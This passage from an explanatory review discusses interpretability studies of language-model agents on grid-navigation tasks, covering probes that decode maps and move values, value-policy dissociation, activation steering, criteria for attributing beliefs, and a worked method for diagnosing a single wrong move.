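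The kind of network also matters. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers, the type of network behind language models, with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Both learned to predict random walks with a fixed endpoint as accurately as possible, but only the transformers had a distinct early stage from which the researchers could read the walker's position and the time.

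GPT-OSS-20B is far larger than these models and reads each new grid from its prompt, so it may work differently. But the small models show that two agents can make equally good moves with different internal representations. If an agent relies mainly on a sense of direction, its moves may poorly match any complete map a probe can produce.

### Decoding the next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the agent's plan. They trained a small transformer on activations from 3,000 runs to predict the next ten moves, and tested it on 300 others. The transformer had to predict all ten moves at once, because if it had predicted them one by one, it could have built a plausible route from its own earlier predictions, even if the activations contained little more than the first move.

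In the ICML version of the paper, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time using activations from after reasoning and 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning, compared with 25% for a random guess. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. In an earlier version, the next-move figures were 53.9% and 40.3%, and the activations from before reasoning were already better at four moves. The researchers interpret this to mean that reasoning makes the next move clearer but the longer plan less clear.

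Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat on long sequences, because agents tend to keep going in the same direction. If an agent does so 60% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the grid can guess that five moves all go in one particular direction and be right 3.2% of the time. Guessing each move at random would get all five right only 0.1% of the time. A decoder that had learned which sequences are common would be a better baseline.

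A second difficulty is that the agent gets a fresh prompt at every step, so it had not already decided on the later moves. A decoder might predict them from the positions of the agent and the goal. On the open 4 by 4 map, anyone who knows that G is above and to the right can predict a series of moves up and right, whether or not the agent has planned them. To test for this, an evaluator could train the same decoder on the true positions and walls instead of the activations. If it did just as well, the results would show that the activations contain information about the grid, but not that they contain a plan.

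The decoder's estimates of how many moves remained are inconclusive. The median error was one step, and the average error was 0.12 steps because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. But the true average was 4.93 steps, so a decoder that always answered five would have had an average error of 0.07.

The decoder's accuracy on the next move also helps in judging the decoded maps. After reasoning, the model has usually chosen the move it is about to write, yet the decoder got that move wrong a third of the time. A probe can therefore miss information that the model clearly has, so a wall may be missing from the decoded map even if the model has represented it.

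### When does a decoded map count as a belief?

An evaluator who attributes an agent's failure to a wrong belief has to assume that the decoded map shows what the agent believes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed for calling a pattern of activations a representation. The pattern must carry information about something, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent that thing, so that errors can explain failures.

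GPT-OSS-20B's decoded map meets the first criterion, at least for the rough positions of the agent and the goal. The patching experiments tested the second and found no sign that the model uses the map in any single layer. The recovery rate relies on the third, which *Representation in large language models* rejects as a requirement. One reason is that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success in a particular task. For example, an agent could cross an open room using a picture of the grid that has every wall wrong but the goal in the right direction.

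*Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, also emphasises use. Information that an outside decoder could read may not count as a representation if the rest of the system cannot access it, because it then plays no part in producing or explaining behaviour.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because many internal structures may happen to satisfy one of them. Uniformity means that the same kind of representation works across different subjects, so a probe can reveal beliefs about subjects it wasn't trained on. A decoded map that shows the agent in several cells at once does poorly on coherence. One probe works for all five grid sizes, which is some evidence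 of uniformity. A harder test would be to apply the probe, without retraining, to a grid drawn with different symbols or printed as a list of connected cells.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether beliefs help to predict what a model does, without looking at its activations. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions that all depended on the same unknown fact. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then summarised a model's answers to some of the questions as a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

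The predictions worked well for the most capable models, putting the answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They worked much less well for weaker models, whose decisions also depended more on how the researchers phrased equivalent choices. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

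They also found that beliefs shift during reasoning. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had followed. This matters for the recovery rate, which compares a map decoded before reasoning with a move chosen after it. If the agent notices a wall while reasoning, the decoded map is out of date by the time the agent moves.

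The cases in this study were uncertain, and each called for a single decision, whereas a visible grid leaves nothing uncertain for an agent that reads it correctly. Still, an evaluator could use the same approach to find out what an agent believes about a wall. For the wall at (2,4), the evaluator could ask these questions in separate conversations, so that they don't influence the move:

| Question | Answer if the agent believes in the wall | Answer if it does not |
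|---|---|---|
| Is (2,4) open? | no | yes |
| Where does UP lead from (3,4)? | (3,4) | (2,4) |
| How many steps is it from (3,4) to the goal? | 4 | 2 |

If an agent that goes up from (3,4) consistently gives the answers in the last column, a wrong belief is a good explanation for the move. If it consistently gives the answers in the middle column, it knows about the wall, and the mistake must have another cause.

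## When the agent has the right information and still moves wrongly

An agent that knows where the walls are still has to work out which move is best and then make it. Luo and colleagues found that language models often make a worse move even when their activations contain the information that another move is better. They call this value-policy dissociation. A move's value is how good its consequences are, which on a grid means how few steps remain to the goal after it.

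### Reading the value of each move

The experiment used GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 1,400 maps of 5 by 5 cells. Each prompt gives the coordinates of the agent and the goal and lists every cell seen so far as free or blocked, so the model doesn't have to remember anything or search for the goal. The only thing it doesn't know is what is in the cells it hasn't yet come near.

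In one of their examples, the agent is at [1,1] and the goal at [1,4]. The column comes first, and counting starts from 0 in the bottom left corner. The agent has just found that the cell above it is blocked, which leaves three moves:

| Move | Next cell | Steps left on the known map | Steps left if there were no walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | [0,1] | 4 | 4 |
| RIGHT | [2,1] | 4 | 4 |
| DOWN | [1,0] | 6 | 4 |

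The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the third column from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The probe predicts one distance for each of the four directions, and it counts as correct if the best move has the shortest predicted distance. It also did well where a known wall forces a detour, so it was not just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

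Hidden cells matter less here than in most partly hidden grids. The researchers calculated distances using only what the prompt shows and treated unseen cells as open, so they never count a move as a mistake because of a wall the agent hasn't seen.

The prompt tells the model that an unknown cell is not necessarily free, so a cautious agent might prefer six steps through cells it has seen to four through cells it hasn't. The researchers would count its move as wrong. But caution doesn't explain why an agent would keep going back and forth between two cells it already knows.

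### How often the probe was right and the model wrong

The researchers compared the probe's best move with the model's choice in the same states:

| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

When GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move, the probe still ranked the best one first 99.5% of the time. For all three models, the probe was about as accurate in states where the model moved badly as in other states. This suggests that the bad moves didn't come from bad estimates of distance.

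These percentages probably overstate how many different situations the models get wrong, because an agent stuck between two cells makes the same mistake over and over. A successful run on a grid this small takes perhaps five steps, while a failed one lasts all 24. GPT-OSS-20B failed on 45% of the maps, so if every step counts equally, failed runs supply about 80% of its decisions.

The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. There are only 600 ways to place an agent and a goal on 25 cells, and the 1,200 training maps probably covered most of them. The probe could have learned which direction goes with each pair of positions, even if the model never compared the moves. An evaluator could test this by leaving some pairs out of the training maps and scoring the probe only on those.

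### Pushing the model towards the better move

If the model has the information but doesn't use it, strengthening that information might change its choice. Luo and colleagues first changed the activations just enough to alter the four distances the probe reads from them. This had little effect on the models' choices, so a model doesn't necessarily use the direction in which a probe can read a value.

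They then looked at how the activations change when the values really change:

1. Take a prompt in which the agent has just found a wall, and make a copy in which that cell is free.
2. Record how the activations and the probe's four distances differ between the two prompts.
3. Repeat this for many pairs, and fit a linear rule that turns a change in distances into the usual change in activations.
4. During a run, use the rule to find the change that would make the better move look shorter and the model's own choice look longer. Add it to the activations.

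The researchers call this Natural Value Transport. They compared it with changes of the same size in the probe's direction, a random direction, and a direction fitted to shuffled pairs. Natural Value Transport shifted the models' preferences towards the better move more consistently than any of these, mainly in the later layers. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

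They then steered the models through whole runs on 100 test maps:

| Model | Success rate | Runs with a loop | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |

The smallest model's gain is hard to attribute to chance. Even if steering had made all 14 of its successful runs fail and 30 failed runs succeed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The gain for GPT-OSS-20B is less certain. If steering made ten failed runs succeed and four successful runs fail, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

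The researchers used the random and shuffled directions only to measure preferences, not to steer whole runs, so these controls don't show whether any disturbance could free an agent from a loop. The researchers also replaced moves into known walls or off the grid with the highest-scored valid move. This replacement rule could account for part of the gain if the scores came from the probe or if the rule applied only to steered runs.

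Steering also left most of the failures uncorrected. GPT-OSS-20B still failed on 36 of the 100 maps, although an agent that followed the probe should reach the goal almost every time. The researchers steered the model instead of letting the probe choose its moves because they wanted to know whether the model's own choice would change.

They found a similar pattern in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a request. The probe compared two products the agent could click on. They estimated the value of each click by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the rewards. In 40 to 44% of comparisons, the probe picked the better product and the model picked the worse one. The reverse happened in 8 to 13%. Steering raised the average reward (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.473 to 0.501 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.417 to 0.458 for GPT-OSS-20B and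 from 0.358 to 0.452 for Qwen2.5-32B.

The shopping result makes it less likely that the gap is specific to small grids. But the probe was right only about 80% of the time on the shopping task, and matching words in the request to words in the product listing was already an effective way to choose.

### Wrong beliefs or unused information?

Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of GPT-OSS-20B's failures to an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, mainly because of the recovery rate. Luo and colleagues found that the same model's picture was good. From its activations, a linear probe labelled 96% of cells correctly as free, blocked or unseen, and it got all 25 right in 72% of states. Both groups ran the model at low reasoning effort, but their tests differed in other ways:

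| | Arghal and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cells inside the outer wall | 25 to 169 | 25 |
| Map in the prompt | a drawing of the whole grid | a list of the cells seen so far |
| Main probe | two-layer, with the cell's coordinates as input | linear, with a separate output for each move or cell |
| What the main probe decodes | the contents of each cell | the steps left after each move |

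Size can be at most part of the explanation. A map of 169 cells is harder to represent than one of 25, but the smallest grids of Arghal and colleagues also have 25 cells inside the wall. GPT-OSS-20B chose an optimal move on those grids 97.3% of the time, compared with only 62.3% in the other study. Hidden walls, the different prompt and the weight of long failed runs may all contribute to this difference. Whatever the cause, the model makes few wrong moves on a small grid it can see in full, so there are few mistakes there for unused information to explain.

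A linear probe with separate outputs succeeded, which suggests that Arghal and colleagues' linear probe did badly because of its design, and that the model may encode at least small maps linearly.

Choosing a move also requires less information than drawing a map. A wall in a far corner may not affect the next step, so a model can have a poor map and still rank its moves correctly. But it needs fairly precise distances, because a move towards the goal leaves the agent only two steps closer than a move away from it. The distance probes of Arghal and colleagues were off by about three steps on average. Errors of that size would often put the moves in the wrong order, unless they were nearly the same for all four directions.

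Reasoning may explain part of the gap for GPT-OSS-20B. Both groups read its activations before it reasoned, and a correct ranking could be lost while the model writes its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues found that the written reasoning influences the model's action much more than the prompt does. But reasoning can't be the only cause, because the Qwen models show the same gap even though they have no separate reasoning mode and were prompted to answer without an explanation.

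An evaluator could compare the two accounts by training the four-distance probe on the runs that Arghal and colleagues released. If the decoded map lacks a wall but the probe still ranks the right move first, the missing wall is a poor explanation for the mistake. If the probe also ranks the wrong move first, a wrong belief becomes a more likely explanation.

The study by Okcu and colleagues came out of a project at SPAR, a mentoring programme for research on AI safety. Mario Giulianelli and Raghu Arghal led the project, which set out to measure the belief-action gap, the mismatch between what an agent believes about the world and what it does. This gap is broader than value-policy dissociation because it includes failures of planning. For example, an agent that knows where every wall is but wrongly concludes that the left-hand route is shorter has a belief-action gap but no value-policy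 dissociation, because its move matches its ranking.

### Is this a lack of capability or of goal pursuit?

Arguably, an agent with value-policy dissociation is not fully goal-directed, because it works out which move is better, or nearly does, and then makes another. Steering gave the models no new facts about the test maps, yet they succeeded more often, which suggests that they already had useful information they weren't using.

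One can also argue that the agent lacks a capability, because using information to make a decision is itself an ability. Someone who recognises a face but can't recall the name may be trying as hard as they can. Likewise, if no amount of effort would let the agent turn its ranking into the right move, it has no unused ability to reach the goal.

We can't use steering to decide between these views. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model is its core mathematical function. If so, changing the activations changes how that function runs, and success under steering shows what an altered model can do. Success with a different prompt would be better evidence of what the original model can do.

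Two changes to the prompt would help explain the wrong moves. The evaluator could ask the model to state how far it would be from the goal after each possible move before choosing one. If it then chooses well, it had the ability but wasn't using it by default. The evaluator could also keep the map and name a different goal. An agent that can't turn rankings into moves should do badly with any goal of similar difficulty, so if it does badly only with G, the problem has more to do with how it pursues G.

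Inability seems the more likely explanation for the models that Luo and colleagues tested, because moving back and forth between two cells brings the agent no closer to anything, and the same gap appeared in shopping. But indifference to the goal could also produce these loops, so the prompt changes would still be worth trying.

Behaviour alone can reveal a related gap, between writing a plan and acting step by step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models planning tasks in plain language and checked every action against a hidden formal model. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write out a whole plan, but no set-up solved more than 40% when it had to act step by step. The paper proves that acting is never harder, given enough calls, because an acting agent can always request the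 task description, write the same plan and carry it out. The shortfall therefore lies in the agent. Most failed runs ended with an action that the rules did not allow at that point, and the agents seldom checked the current state before acting.

### Reading and changing the current sub-goal

A wrong move may also serve a sub-goal that the evaluator hasn't considered. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for sub-goals inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B while it wrote programs with two to four parts, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that copy information between tokens, whose combined output indicates which part the model will write next.

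To read this output, the researchers added it to a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was taking place. When the output came from three tokens before the model began a part, the answer matched what the model then wrote in about 90% of cases. They also copied the output into a program in another language, and the model began the same operation there in up to 96% of cases. Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones, so these figures are somewhat high.

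The model appears to work out its sub-goal repeatedly from the prompt instead of carrying it forward. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what the heads read from the task description halfway through one part of the task, the model switched to a different part.

Nobody appears to have tried this on a grid with keys and doors. If it worked there, a reading of "fetching the key" just before a wrong move would be fairly direct evidence of a competing sub-goal. A reading of "going to G" would be less conclusive, because goals can also affect the model's output without going through the 122 heads. The model could still do most of its tasks when the researchers cut those heads off from the task description.

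### Diagnosing one wrong move

Suppose an evaluator adds a useless key (K) to the example map with a wall below the goal:

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5
0 # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ G #
2 # _ _ _ # #
3 # _ _ A _ #
4 # _ _ _ K #
5 # # # # # #
```

The only optimal move from (3,3) is UP, which leaves two steps. The agent goes RIGHT, which leaves four. Since a model's answers vary, the evaluator first repeats the prompt 20 times. If the agent goes right only once, the move was probably a random slip. Suppose it does so 14 times. The evaluator can then ask four questions in order:

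| Question | Test | What a yes supports | What a no supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent misread the grid? | Ask whether (2,4) is open | A wrong belief, since RIGHT would be optimal without that wall | Another cause |
| Can it plan the route in isolation? | Give it a list of connected cells and ask for a shortest path | It has the planning skill | A limit on its capability |
| Does the move serve another object? | Remove the key, or move it to (4,1) | A competing goal, if the agent stops going right | The key is not the cause |
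| Was the better move decodable? | Use a probe trained on other grids to predict the steps left after each move | Information that the agent did not use | The agent never ranked the moves correctly, or the probe missed it |

The question about the key has to come before the one about the probe, because the probe measures distance to G. An agent heading for the key could have an accurate ranking for G and not be acting on it. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that looks incompetent may be keeping good track of its distance to a different target.

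Suppose the agent says in 19 of 20 separate conversations that (2,4) is a wall, and gives the correct path in 18 of 20. It still moves right 13 times out of 20 without the key, and 14 times out of 20 with the key at (4,1). The wrong move is then unlikely to be caused by misreading the grid, an inability to plan, or the key.

The evaluator needs to test the probe on more than one map, because it reads activations from before the model reasons, and repeating the same prompt gives the same result. Rotating and reflecting the map gives eight versions to test. If the probe ranks the correct move first in seven of them, the activations probably encode that move, since a probe that ignored walls would rate UP and RIGHT equally and do this well only about 4% of the time.

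That would be a case of value-policy dissociation, and the evaluator would still need to check whether the agent could have done better. Suppose the agent often ends its written reasoning after noting that G is one column to the right. When the prompt asks it to compare all four moves first, it correctly moves up 19 times out of 20. The agent then had the ability to choose correctly but didn't use it under the original prompt, which counts as a shortfall in goal-directedness at that prompt and level of reasoning effort.
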